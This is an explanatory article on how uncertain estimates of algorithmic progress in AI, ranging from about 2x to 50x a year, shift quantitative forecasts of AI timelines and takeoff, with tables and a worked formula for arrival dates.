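# How uncertainty about algorithmic progress affects forecasts of AI timelines and takeoff

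## What is algorithmic progress, and where does it enter a forecast?

Algorithmic progress in AI is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a system to a fixed level of capability. It comes from better model designs, training methods and data. Epoch AI's research page *AI software progress* counts all three as efficiency gains because each reduces the computation needed. Some authors prefer the term "software progress" because much of the gain may come from data rather than from algorithms in the strict sense.

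Most quantitative forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive start by estimating how much computing power developers will have and how much they will need. But the same amount of computation produced more capability in 2026 than in 2016, so a forecast that counts only chips and budgets will tend to predict too late a date. The size of this gain is hard to estimate. In Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026 (*The least understood driver of AI progress*), Anson Ho guessed that efficiency grows about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.

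### Training compute, and doing the same with less of it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. An outsider can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* makes this estimate for AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that helped start the deep-learning boom. AlexNet's developers trained it on two graphics chips for five to six days. At 1.58 trillion operations a second per chip and an assumed one-third utilisation, that comes to about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

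For language models, training compute is approximately 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training compute has grown enormously since AlexNet. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes Epoch AI's estimates of 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its GPT-4 (2023).

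AlexNet is also the baseline for the classic example of algorithmic progress. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how little compute later designs needed to match AlexNet's performance on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test. By 2019, the most efficient design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Their summary for a general audience, OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, describes this as a halving every 16 months and compares it with Moore's law, which would have cut the cost of the same computation by a factor of 11 over the period.

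A more recent pair of language models shows the same thing at a much larger scale. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 that December. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours, while DeepSeek used 2.788 million on inferior chips for a model that performed as well or better. The shortcut above gives a rough check on whether the FLOP differed by a similar factor. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says Llama has 11 times as many activated parameters (those that take part in processing each token), and Willison's *DeepSeek v3* says both models learned from about 15 trillion tokens. Llama's training should therefore have taken about 11 times as many FLOP. Some observers doubt DeepSeek's figures.

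This pair isn't enough to estimate a rate of progress, which takes many models over several years. An elevenfold gain in five months works out to more than 300x a year, but that probably reflects the difference between two companies' methods more than the speed of the field.

### What the definition takes in

The definition includes gains from many causes, such as a new architecture, a better split of the same compute budget between parameters and data, cleaner text, and distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation makes compute harder to account for. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of BERT, an earlier language model, for 3% of its training compute, but that figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT itself. A developer can use distillation to reach an existing capability with little additional compute, but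 that does not mean the technique would make the best model more capable.

Estimates also differ in which stages of training they cover. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ho's tenfold guess from 2026 also includes post-training, the later stages that turn such a model into an assistant or teach it to reason at length. Lower costs for running a finished model and cheaper chips are both separate from these training improvements.

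For forecasting, the distinction between catch-up progress and frontier progress matters more than any of these. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (Scher, 2025) defines catch-up progress as the fall in the compute needed for something that a model has already done. Researchers can observe it directly from release dates, test scores and compute estimates. Frontier progress is the amount by which better algorithms raise the best attainable capability, for a given growth in compute. Measuring it would require knowing what the methods of 2012 would have achieved with vastly more compute, and nobody ran that experiment. The AlexNet study measures catch-up, but forecasting AI that does not yet exist requires the frontier rate. Either rate could be higher. Distillation and imitation speed up catch-up, but if extra compute yields little at the frontier, better algorithms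 there may be equivalent to a very large increase in compute.

### Converting between a yearly factor and a doubling time

Some authors state the rate as a yearly factor, others as the time in which efficiency doubles. The efficiency doubling time is the same thing as the halving time of the compute needed for a fixed capability. The conversion is:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln(yearly factor)

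A doubling time of m months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2^(12/m). A third convention counts orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so growth of 10x a year is 1 OOM a year.

| Yearly factor | Doubling time | OOMs per year | Gain over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 32 months | 0.11 | 2.2x |
| 2x | 12 months | 0.30 | 8x |
| 3x | 7.6 months | 0.48 | 27x |
| 10x | 3.6 months | 1.00 | 1,000x |
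| 50x | 2.1 months | 1.70 | 125,000x |

The central estimate of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, a halving about every 8 months, is equivalent to about 2.8x a year, so it matches the "3x a year" that later writers attribute to them, apart from rounding. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares their figure with two others, of about 4x and about 3x a year, by expressing all three as halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months respectively.

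Doubling times can make large differences between fast growth rates look small. Moving from 2x to 3x a year shortens the doubling time by more than four months, while moving from 10x to 50x shortens it by only a month and a half. Yet the second change adds 0.7 OOMs of growth a year, compared with less than 0.2 for the first. The OOM column is the most useful for most forecasting purposes, because growth in OOMs adds up from year to year.

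### Effective compute and the compute requirement

Effective compute combines the two kinds of growth by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gained since a stated base year. The OpenAI post compares this to adjusting dollars for inflation: a FLOP in 2019 could accomplish more than a FLOP in 2012, so adding them without an adjustment makes little sense.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses GPT-2 and GPT-4 as an example. Training compute grew about 10,000-fold between the two models, and four years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year add a further factor of about 80. GPT-4 therefore had about 800,000 times the effective compute of GPT-2, meaning that a developer using GPT-2's methods would have needed about 800,000 times GPT-2's training compute to match GPT-4.

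Behind the multiplication lies a simple picture. Suppose that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k, the slope of the line, measures how much capability rises with more compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. If researchers raise b by Δb, the whole line moves up. A developer can then get more capability from the same compute, or the same capability from compute smaller by a factor of e^(Δb/k). That factor is the efficiency gain. If new methods also change k, the gain depends on how much compute the developer uses, and a single yearly rate no longer describes it.

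For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculate effective compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the parameter count and D is the quantity of data, both scaled up to account for algorithmic progress. Each scaling factor grows exponentially at its own rate. Since N and D are multiplied, these growth rates add. If parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12, effective compute would double every 8.

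Extrapolating their estimates from 2014 to 2023, they get a factor of about 22,000 from algorithms and about a million from physical compute, which together make a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute. They are rightly wary of the algorithmic figure. No model in their data matched an older model's performance with even 10,000 times less compute. The figure combines many smaller gains, some of which may not have been available to a small model.

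A forecast also needs a compute requirement, which is the amount of compute the forecaster assumes would suffice to train the AI in question, assuming the algorithms of a base year. That AI is usually AGI (artificial general intelligence, which can do essentially any cognitive task as well as a human professional) or "transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, defines the requirement as the compute that experts in 2020 would have needed to train AGI if they had been given a huge quantity of compute and two to five years to experiment with it. Davidson's median estimate was 10³⁶ FLOP, nearly eleven orders of magnitude more than it took to train GPT-4.

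Nobody can measure this compute requirement, and it may not exist, because AGI may need an idea that no amount of compute could have replaced in 2020. Within the framework, algorithmic progress reduces the physical compute needed to meet the requirement.

### Timelines and takeoff

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating a modest share of work to automating all of it and beyond. Two forecasters could agree on AGI in 2035 but disagree about takeoff, with one expecting a decade of gradual automation beforehand and the other expecting a single year.

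Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that adopting AI would be profitable and that organisations could do it within a year if they made it a priority. He concedes that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary. Other writers use a later starting point. In *Superintelligence*, for example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level AI to AI far beyond that level.

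Timelines and takeoff are still connected. In Davidson's framework, if AGI needs less compute, it arrives sooner, and the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate 100% also tends to be shorter, because the remaining compute gap is smaller and there is more room to raise spending quickly.

### Where the rate enters

Forecasters use the rate of algorithmic progress to project how quickly the gap to a compute requirement will close, to help estimate the returns to research, and to define the unit in which they count "years of progress".

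The most familiar use of algorithmic progress in a forecast is to help close the gap between today's effective compute and the amount required. Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of software efficiency, FLOP per dollar, and dollars spent, so their growth rates add when measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs). If software efficiency grows 2x a year, it contributes 0.3 OOMs annually towards the requirement, and at 10x a year it contributes 1 OOM, whatever happens to chips and budgets.

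The returns to software R&D, which economists of AI write as r, are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If cumulative research input doubled three times over some period and efficiency also doubled three times, r is 1. If better measurement shows that efficiency doubled six times, r is 2. The past rate of efficiency gains therefore bears on what automated researchers could do later, including whether r exceeds 1, the threshold used in the debate over self-sustaining acceleration. Unlike the gap-closing use, this inference also requires an estimate of research input, and it attributes the whole gain to research, even any part that came from training bigger models.

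A forecaster might measure algorithmic progress in years, writing for example that automated research would fit five years of progress into one. If efficiency grows 3x a year, that means a 243-fold gain, and at 10x a year it means a 100,000-fold gain. The same claim therefore produces very different results in a model that uses effective compute. The forecaster can reduce this problem by defining "five years of progress" as the improvement in capability that people actually saw over five years, however many orders of magnitude lay behind it. But the forecaster then has to say how much of that improvement came from algorithms and how much from larger training runs, which again depends on the uncertain rate of algorithmic progress.

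### The families of model

Compute-requirement models compare a probability distribution over the compute needed for transformative AI with projected growth in effective compute, which gives a probability of arrival for each year. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is the best-known example. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* is similar and lets users adjust spending, hardware, algorithmic progress and the compute requirement.

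Economic simulations of takeoff add a feedback loop in which AI that automates parts of research and the wider economy speeds up progress in software and hardware and growth in investment. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model is the leading example.

Time-horizon models replace the compute requirement with a measure of what AI can do. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, which developed the measure, usually uses a 50% success rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) multiplies training compute by an algorithmic factor to get effective compute, and assumes that the time horizon is a smooth function of effective compute.

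Scenario forecasts such as *AI 2027* (Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) describe a possible sequence of events with dates, based on quantitative models of timelines and takeoff.

Models of a software intelligence explosion hold hardware fixed, so algorithmic progress is the only source of growth. Researchers use them to study whether AI systems that improve AI software could keep accelerating progress.

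## How uncertain is the rate of algorithmic progress?

Forecasters who account for algorithmic progress have to pick a yearly rate, and published rates vary widely. Many used 3x a year, from the 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. That figure is now mostly of historical interest because it covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023, which excludes the reasoning models that developers began to release in late 2024.

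The uncertainty around the estimate has also grown. The original paper gave a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the halving time, equivalent to about 1.8x to 6.3x a year. Anson Ho's February 2026 newsletter article for Epoch AI gives a new interval of 1.5x to 64x a year, based on updated data. The central estimate stayed the same, but the top of the interval rose about tenfold.

### The main estimates

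In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker measure how much the time horizon rises with training compute within families of models that share the same algorithms. They attribute the growth that compute can't explain to algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a capability score that combines dozens of benchmarks. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, by Scher, measures more directly how fast the compute needed for each level of capability falls. For each level, Scher draws a line through the models that set successive records for reaching it with the least compute, and measures the line's slope. Anson Ho's tenfold guess is a judgement based on all this work.

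*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, late October 2026) gives the newest estimate. The estimate mainly concerns the compute needed to run a finished model, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Interval | Doubling time in months (across the interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95%, revised) | 8 (20 to 2) |
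| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3.5x | 2x to 40x (95%) | 6.6 (12 to 2.3) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025, main method | Mostly pre-training | 6x | 2x to 50x (95%, across model families) | 4.6 (12 to 2.1) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025, direct observation | Mostly pre-training | 10x | 2x to 400x (lowest and highest results) | 3.6 (12 to 1.4) |
| Scher, 2025, overall guess | Catch-up, including post-training | 20x | 2x to 200x (80%) | 2.8 (12 to 1.6) |
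| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | All training | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) | 3.6 (12 to 2.1) |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly running costs | 2.5x | 1.5x to 7.5x (95%) | 9 (20 to 4) |

Scher's estimate of 20x lies between his two main results, a median of 16x a year across capability levels and an average of about 60x using his own weights. He chose it after considering the rest of the literature. For the main method of Ho, Denain and colleagues, the table uses the interval from Anson Ho's later summary, but the lower bound in the paper is 1x, which would mean no progress.

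Ho's summary also lists a 20x estimate from that paper and attributes it to an ordinary least-squares regression. In the paper, the 20x figure is for a single model family, Llama 3.1, while a regression across all models gives 2.7x to 3.5x. According to the paper, the regression is biased towards low rates because newer models tend to have both better algorithms and more compute. Neither number adds much to the main estimate.

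The intervals cover different kinds of uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval allows for noise in the data but assumes that the statistical model is right. The 80% intervals are personal judgements, which can also allow for the model being wrong. Several of the estimates also rely on Epoch AI's figures for training compute, so errors in those figures would tend to affect them all.

Tadepalli's interval is the narrowest, but it's a weak reason to narrow the range. Half of the weight goes to *The Price of Progress* (2025), which found that the algorithmic part of the fall in the price of running open models was about 3x a year. The other half is split equally among the 2024 pre-training estimate, an estimate for image classifiers, and an estimate of only 1.09x a year for language-model innovations whose benefit doesn't depend on scale. Tadepalli sets the width of the combined interval by averaging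 the widths of the four sources' intervals. This ignores the disagreement between the sources, and the slowest of the four rates falls well outside the combined interval. Tadepalli also leaves out the higher estimates by Scher and by Ho, Denain and colleagues.

Other work from 2026 repeats the earlier range of estimates. *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026) uses about 6x a year and advises readers to check for newer estimates. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) cites a range of 3x to 60x. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November, puts growth in training compute at 5x a year. It names software efficiency as a driver of progress but gives no rate for it.

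### Why the estimates differ

Researchers have too few models to work with. An estimate needs each model's release date, capability and training compute, and developers often keep training compute secret. Benchmarks also saturate within a year or two, which makes it hard to compare old and new models on the same scale. With only a handful of models per trend line, one unusual model can produce an absurd slope. One of Scher's capability levels gives a rate of 30,000x a year. In an example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Taken at face value, that implies a rate of 5¹², or about 240 million x a year.

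Ho, Denain and colleagues use more elaborate statistics, but their estimate is still uncertain because it depends on k, the slope of the line relating capability to the logarithm of compute. With their average k of 0.168 and a yearly rise in algorithmic quality (Δb) of 0.297, the efficiency gain, e^(Δb/k), is about 6x a year. But they could estimate k from only three families of four models each. The Llama 2 family has a k of 0.20, which implies 4x a year, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which implies 20x. When k is lower, compute explains less of the improvement and algorithms must explain more. Because k is in the exponent, a modest error in it causes a large error in the rate.

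The 2024 paper also ignored differences between developers, treating algorithmic quality as dependent only on the date. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this can bias the estimate of algorithmic progress in either direction. If the developers with the best algorithms also train the biggest models, the analysis will attribute some of the gains from their algorithms to compute, and the estimate will be too low. If the developers with the least compute have the most efficient algorithms, the estimate will be too high. According to Ho, the true growth rate, measured in orders of magnitude per year, could be as much as nine times slower than his paper's estimate. That would reduce 3x a year to about 1.1x.

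Most of the estimates barely account for post-training, because there is hardly any public data on how much compute it uses. Post-training probably matters a great deal. Ho's survey cites gains of 5x to 30x from individual post-training techniques, and about 10x from early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests. These are one-off gains, so they can't simply be read as yearly rates. Leaving out post-training usually makes an estimate too low. But if a study tests the finished model and counts only its pre-training compute, the uncounted compute will look like an efficiency gain and push the estimate up.

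Better data also raises the measured rate, by an uncertain amount. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* examines a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. With the data and model size held constant, efficiency rose about 1.6x a year between 2019 and 2026. A rough allowance for better data and better use of it raises this to about 2.2x.

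Steven Byrnes gets a similar result in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. His example is nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 but, seven years later, cost about 1/600 as much to train. He tentatively attributes 6x of this reduction to cheaper hardware, 5x to learning algorithms, 2.5x to tuning the code to the hardware, and 8x to data. The factors other than cheaper hardware multiply to 100x, or about 1.9x a year. He thinks core learning algorithms have improved by only about 30% a year since 2018, excluding the Transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) and one correction to how developers scaled it.

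Finally, Scher measures catch-up rather than frontier progress. Distillation may not be the main reason for his higher figure. When Ho, Denain and colleagues added distilled models to their data, their central estimate fell from 6x to 5x. Tracking the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones had a larger effect, raising the estimate from 6x to 9x.

### Four uncertainties behind one interval

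An interval such as 2x to 50x covers only uncertainty about the recent rate of algorithmic progress. Forecasters apply that rate to future years, to tasks harder than those in any benchmark, and to levels of efficiency that nobody has reached, each of which adds uncertainty.

The past rate is hard to estimate, partly because it may have changed. Ho notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a steady 10x a year would make the later model's methods about a million times more efficient. He finds that hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are. Progress may have been slower for most of the period and sped up recently. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. Ho also notes that capabilities improved in the year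 before he wrote without much growth in training compute. A forecaster could therefore miss a recent acceleration by averaging over a decade, or mistake a one-time gain from reasoning models for a lasting trend by looking only at the past two years.

Whether the rate persists depends partly on growth in compute and research staff. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that algorithmic progress comes from experiments, which need compute. In their model, if growth in compute halves, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency eventually halves too. Tadepalli estimates that staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown about 2.4x a year since late 2022. Neither compute nor staff can keep growing at its recent pace for long. Developers have also used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicate text from training data. AI systems that do research could make up for a shortage of people, but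 perhaps not for a shortage of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the concern that some past advances were useful only because training runs kept growing.

A rate measured on benchmarks may not apply to the work that would make AI transformative. Developers can train models specifically to do well on tests, and better data may help on one test much more than on others. Gundlach warns that the educational text used for training in some of the GPT-2 comparisons may resemble the test used to judge them. Ho thinks such problems should make forecasters only slightly more sceptical of fast progress.

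Some evidence suggests that the gains do carry over. The capability score that Ho, Denain and colleagues use predicts METR's time horizons well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). But METR's tasks are clearly scoped, scored automatically and need little outside context, unlike running a company or a long research programme. Nobody has measured how quickly the compute needed for that kind of work is falling.

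The total gain may also have a ceiling. Byrnes argues that some improvements have hard limits, since a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time and developers can't store a number in less than one bit. Gundlach expects progress in the training contest to level off eventually, though he thinks several more orders of magnitude are possible first. Faster progress would reach a ceiling much sooner. If only three orders of magnitude remain, they would last ten years at 2x a year but less than two years at 50x a year.

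If the recent rate of algorithmic progress is very high, it could fall if the cause was developers quickly adopting a few powerful techniques, or rise further if the cause is that AI systems already do much of the research. Widening the interval for the yearly rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, because a model that draws one rate and holds it constant would extend a short burst into a permanent trend.

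### A working range of 2x to 50x a year

A reasonable range for algorithmic progress over the next few years is 2x to 50x a year, which is Anson Ho's 80% interval. The interval covers all of training, including post-training, and Ho has worked on two of the main estimates and reviewed the others. The range is equivalent to 0.3 to 1.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, with a midpoint of 1 OOM, or 10x. If training compute keeps growing at 5x a year, algorithms would account for about 30% of the growth in effective compute at the bottom of the range and about 70% at the top.

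The low end of the range, about 2x a year, has fairly good support. Both reconstructions of progress since GPT-2 give about that rate, but they study small models and leave out most of post-training. Both limitations probably make the estimates too low for the largest current models. Ho also compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a much later model trained with about the same compute, and gets 2x to 5x a year from their scores on a general knowledge test. A rate below 2x is still possible, especially if Whitfill's argument about differences between laboratories proves important.

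The case for the top of the range, about 50x, is weaker. Rates near 50x come from the upper ends of wide intervals, from the Llama 3.1 family, and from Scher's weighted average, which measures catch-up. Ho, Denain and colleagues say they are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 results than of the others, but found no strong reason to exclude them. Extending the range to 200x or 400x would mean relying on trend lines fitted to very few models. But stopping at 10x would exclude a good part of the evidence from 2023 to 2025, the period most relevant to current systems.

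The range doesn't imply that every rate within it is equally likely, and an 80% interval leaves a 20% chance that the true rate lies outside it. The range also applies only to the next few years. Sustaining 50x per year for a decade would mean about 17 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, so a longer forecast needs separate assumptions about when progress slows.

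## How far does an arrival date move when the rate changes?

A range of 2x to 50x a year for algorithmic progress affects the arrival date less than its width suggests, because growth in training compute closes part of the gap to transformative AI even if algorithms barely improve. The size of the effect depends on how large the gap is, what happens to compute, and how the forecaster chose the compute requirement. A short formula shows how these factors combine. All the waiting times below are illustrations, since nobody knows the true gap.

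### The formula

Let C be the effective compute of today's largest training run and R the compute requirement, both stated in today's algorithms. The gap between them in OOMs is D = log₁₀(R/C). Let h be the yearly growth of training compute and a the yearly growth of training efficiency, also in OOMs. After t years, effective compute will be

C × 10^((h + a)t)

This equals R when (h + a)t = D, so the number of years until arrival, T, is

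T = D / (h + a)

If the gap is 8 OOMs and compute and efficiency each grow by half an OOM a year, the wait is eight years.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Cotra's 2020 forecast, calls finding the date "simple division". Epoch AI's Direct Approach model follows the same logic, but it also allows spending growth to slow and caps algorithmic gains.

To see how sensitive the date is to the rate of algorithmic progress, differentiate T with respect to a:

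∂T/∂a = −D / (h + a)²

The minus sign means faster progress brings an earlier date. The square means the same increase in the rate moves the date much less when effective compute is already growing fast. With a gap of 8 OOMs and compute growing 3.6x a year, adding 0.1 OOMs a year to efficiency growth moves the date about a year earlier if efficiency was growing 2x a year, but less than four months earlier if it was growing 10x.

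The elasticity expresses the same sensitivity in percentages:

elasticity = (a/T) × ∂T/∂a = −a / (h + a)

The elasticity of the wait with respect to a is the percentage change in the wait for a 1% rise in a, and it doesn't depend on the size of the gap. As long as compute is growing, the elasticity is between 0 and −1, so a small percentage error in a always causes a smaller percentage error in the wait. The percentages apply to a, which is measured in OOMs a year, not to the yearly factor. For example, a 10% rise in a from 1 OOM a year raises the yearly factor from 10x to 12.6x. If compute grew 3.6x a year, that would shorten the wait by about 6%.

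The absolute value of the elasticity is the share of growth in effective compute that comes from algorithms. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, notes from May 2025 for an update to the AI 2027 timelines forecast, gives best guesses of 6.3x a year for software and 4.5x for compute, which imply a software share of 55%. The notes also list an estimate of 35% from Epoch AI's website and an informal one of about 50% from Anson Ho. At these shares, a 10% error in *a* would change the wait by roughly 4% to 6%.

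But the elasticity is only accurate for small changes, and the uncertainty about a is large. The value of a at 50x a year is more than five times its value at 2x, so it's better to calculate the dates directly.

### A worked example

Suppose the gap is 8 OOMs and training compute grows 3.6x a year, or 0.56 OOMs. The Bio Anchors retrospective uses that growth rate, based on Epoch AI's data. It is close to the 4x a year that *From AGI to ASI* gives for the largest training runs over the past decade. More recently, in November 2026, Epoch AI (2026) estimated that spending on compute was growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. This is a rougher check, because spending covers more than training runs and each dollar buys more FLOP over time.

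The last column of the table shows what would happen if compute grew only 1.3x a year.

| Efficiency growth per year | Combined growth (OOMs per year) | Elasticity | Years to arrival | Years if compute grows 1.3x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.86 | −0.35 | 9.3 | 19.3 |
| 3x | 1.03 | −0.46 | 7.7 | 13.5 |
| 10x | 1.56 | −0.64 | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| 50x | 2.26 | −0.75 | 3.5 | 4.4 |

With compute growing 3.6x a year, the working range for efficiency gives a wait of 3.5 to 9.3 years. The yearly efficiency factors at the two ends differ 25-fold, but the waits differ only 2.6-fold. Compute adds the same 0.56 OOMs a year in every row, which narrows the spread in waits and limits how late the date can be. If algorithms stopped improving, compute alone would close the gap in 14.4 years.

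A ceiling on efficiency gains would mostly delay the early dates. In Epoch AI's model, the default distribution for the ceiling has a median of about 5 OOMs. Suppose algorithms can gain exactly 5 OOMs. At 50x a year, they would reach that limit in three years. Compute would then close the rest of the gap alone, so the wait would be 5.4 years instead of 3.5. At 2x a year, the wait would still be 9.3 years, because algorithms would have contributed less than 3 OOMs by then.

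### Why slow rates matter more than fast ones

A slowdown in progress moves the arrival date more than an equally large speedup. Compared with a rate of 10x a year, 2x delays arrival by 4.2 years, while 50x brings it forward by only 1.6 years, even though both differ from 10x by 0.7 OOMs a year.

This skew raises the mean wait above the median. If a forecaster puts 25% on 2x, 50% on 10x and 25% on 50x, the mean wait is 5.8 years and the median is 5.1, because the slow case pulls the mean up more than the fast case pulls it down. Using a single "best guess" for the rate misses this effect, and averaging the yearly factors first makes the error larger. With these weights, the average factor is 18x a year, which gives a wait of only 4.4 years. Forecasters should calculate a date for each rate and then average the dates.

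The skew also affects which measurements would be most useful. Raising the rate from 2x to 3x would bring the date forward by about 1.6 years, as much as raising it from 10x to 50x, though 2x and 3x look almost the same in most discussions of algorithmic progress. Going from 50x to 200x, the top of Scher's interval for catch-up progress, would bring the date forward by only about nine months.

High rates still matter. The weighted example gives a one-in-four chance of arrival in 3.5 years, and someone preparing for transformative AI may care more about that chance than about the mean.

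### If growth in compute slows

The rate of algorithmic progress affects the arrival date more when training compute grows more slowly. The 2025 notes on software and hardware predict that growth in training compute will fall from 4.5x a year to 1.55x between 2028 and 2031. The 1.3x a year in the table is lower still, roughly what cheaper chips might provide if developers stopped increasing their budgets.

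If compute grows 1.3x a year, the working range gives waits of 4.4 to 19.3 years. The spread grows from about 6 years to about 15, almost entirely because the late end of the range moves later. The weighted example's mean wait rises to 9.5 years, compared with a median of 7.2. Because compute grows so slowly, the wait is almost inversely proportional to a, with an elasticity of −0.9 when algorithmic progress is 10x a year.

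A slowdown probably wouldn't start immediately, however. If compute grew 3.6x a year for three more years and 1.3x after that, the waits would be:

- 16.1 years with efficiency growing 2x a year
- 6.0 years at 10x
- 3.7 years at 50x

In the fastest case, most of the gap closes before the slowdown begins, so the slowdown delays arrival by only about two months. In the slowest case, it delays arrival by nearly seven years. Uncertainty about compute therefore makes the late dates later without changing the early ones much.

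These figures assume that algorithms keep improving at the same rate when compute growth slows. That may be too optimistic, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that growth in compute may cause much of the measured algorithmic progress.

### Does the rate matter more than the requirement?

The compute requirement is also very uncertain. A range of 5 to 11 OOMs for the gap is wide but not extreme. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast AGI from another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he put at 4.5 to 6 OOMs of effective compute. At the high end, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares about 10²⁴ FLOP for a model like GPT-4 with a median of 10³⁵ for human-level AI, a gap of 11 OOMs. Developers have closed some of that gap since GPT-4.

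With compute growing 3.6x a year, the waits in years are:

| Gap | Efficiency 2x a year | Efficiency 10x a year | Efficiency 50x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 OOMs | 5.8 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 8 OOMs | 9.3 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| 11 OOMs | 12.8 | 7.1 | 4.9 |

At 10x a year, raising the gap from 5 to 11 OOMs lengthens the wait from 3.2 to 7.1 years, a spread of 3.9 years. Holding the gap at 8 OOMs and varying the rate gives a spread of 5.8 years. The rate therefore matters somewhat more here, but this depends on the ranges chosen.

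Ratios show how much the requirement and the rate each affect the wait. The wait is proportional to the gap, so widening the gap from 5 to 11 OOMs multiplies the wait by 2.2. The wait is inversely proportional to combined growth in OOMs per year, so slowing algorithmic progress from 50x to 2x a year multiplies it by 2.6. If a forecaster were confident that the rate was between 2x and 10x, the second ratio would fall to 1.8 and the requirement would matter more than the rate. If compute grew only 1.3x a year, the ratio for the full range of rates would rise to 4.4, and the rate would matter much more than the requirement.

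Mistakes about the rate also matter more in longer forecasts, because they grow every year, while a mistake about the requirement is a fixed number of OOMs. A forecaster who overestimates efficiency growth by 0.2 OOMs a year will overestimate the total efficiency gain by 1 OOM after five years and 2 OOMs after ten. The requirement therefore tends to matter more when forecasters think AI is close and the main question is how much more capability it needs, and the rate when the gap is large and its size is fairly well known.

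The Bio Anchors retrospective similarly argues that when the gap is 12 OOMs, differences in Cotra's assumptions about how long a task the AI must be able to plan for hardly matter compared with algorithmic progress. The formula supports this for modest differences, since 1 OOM is only 8% of a 12-OOM gap, but not for large ones. If the true gap were 6 OOMs, setting the requirement 6 OOMs too high would double the estimated wait, whatever the rate.

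#### When the requirement uses old algorithms

So far, D has been the gap assuming today's algorithms. But forecasters often state the requirement assuming an earlier year's algorithms. To find the remaining gap, they have to subtract the efficiency gained since then, and that gain depends on the same uncertain rate.

Suppose a forecaster puts the requirement at 10³⁶ FLOP in 2020 algorithms, and the largest training run in 2026 used 10²⁷ FLOP. Before counting any algorithmic progress, that run falls 9 OOMs short. Six years of progress at 2x a year would have removed 1.8 OOMs, leaving 7.2 OOMs and a wait of 8.4 years. At 10x a year, progress would have removed 6 OOMs, leaving a wait of 1.9 years. At 50x, it would have removed more than 10 OOMs, and developers should already have AGI.

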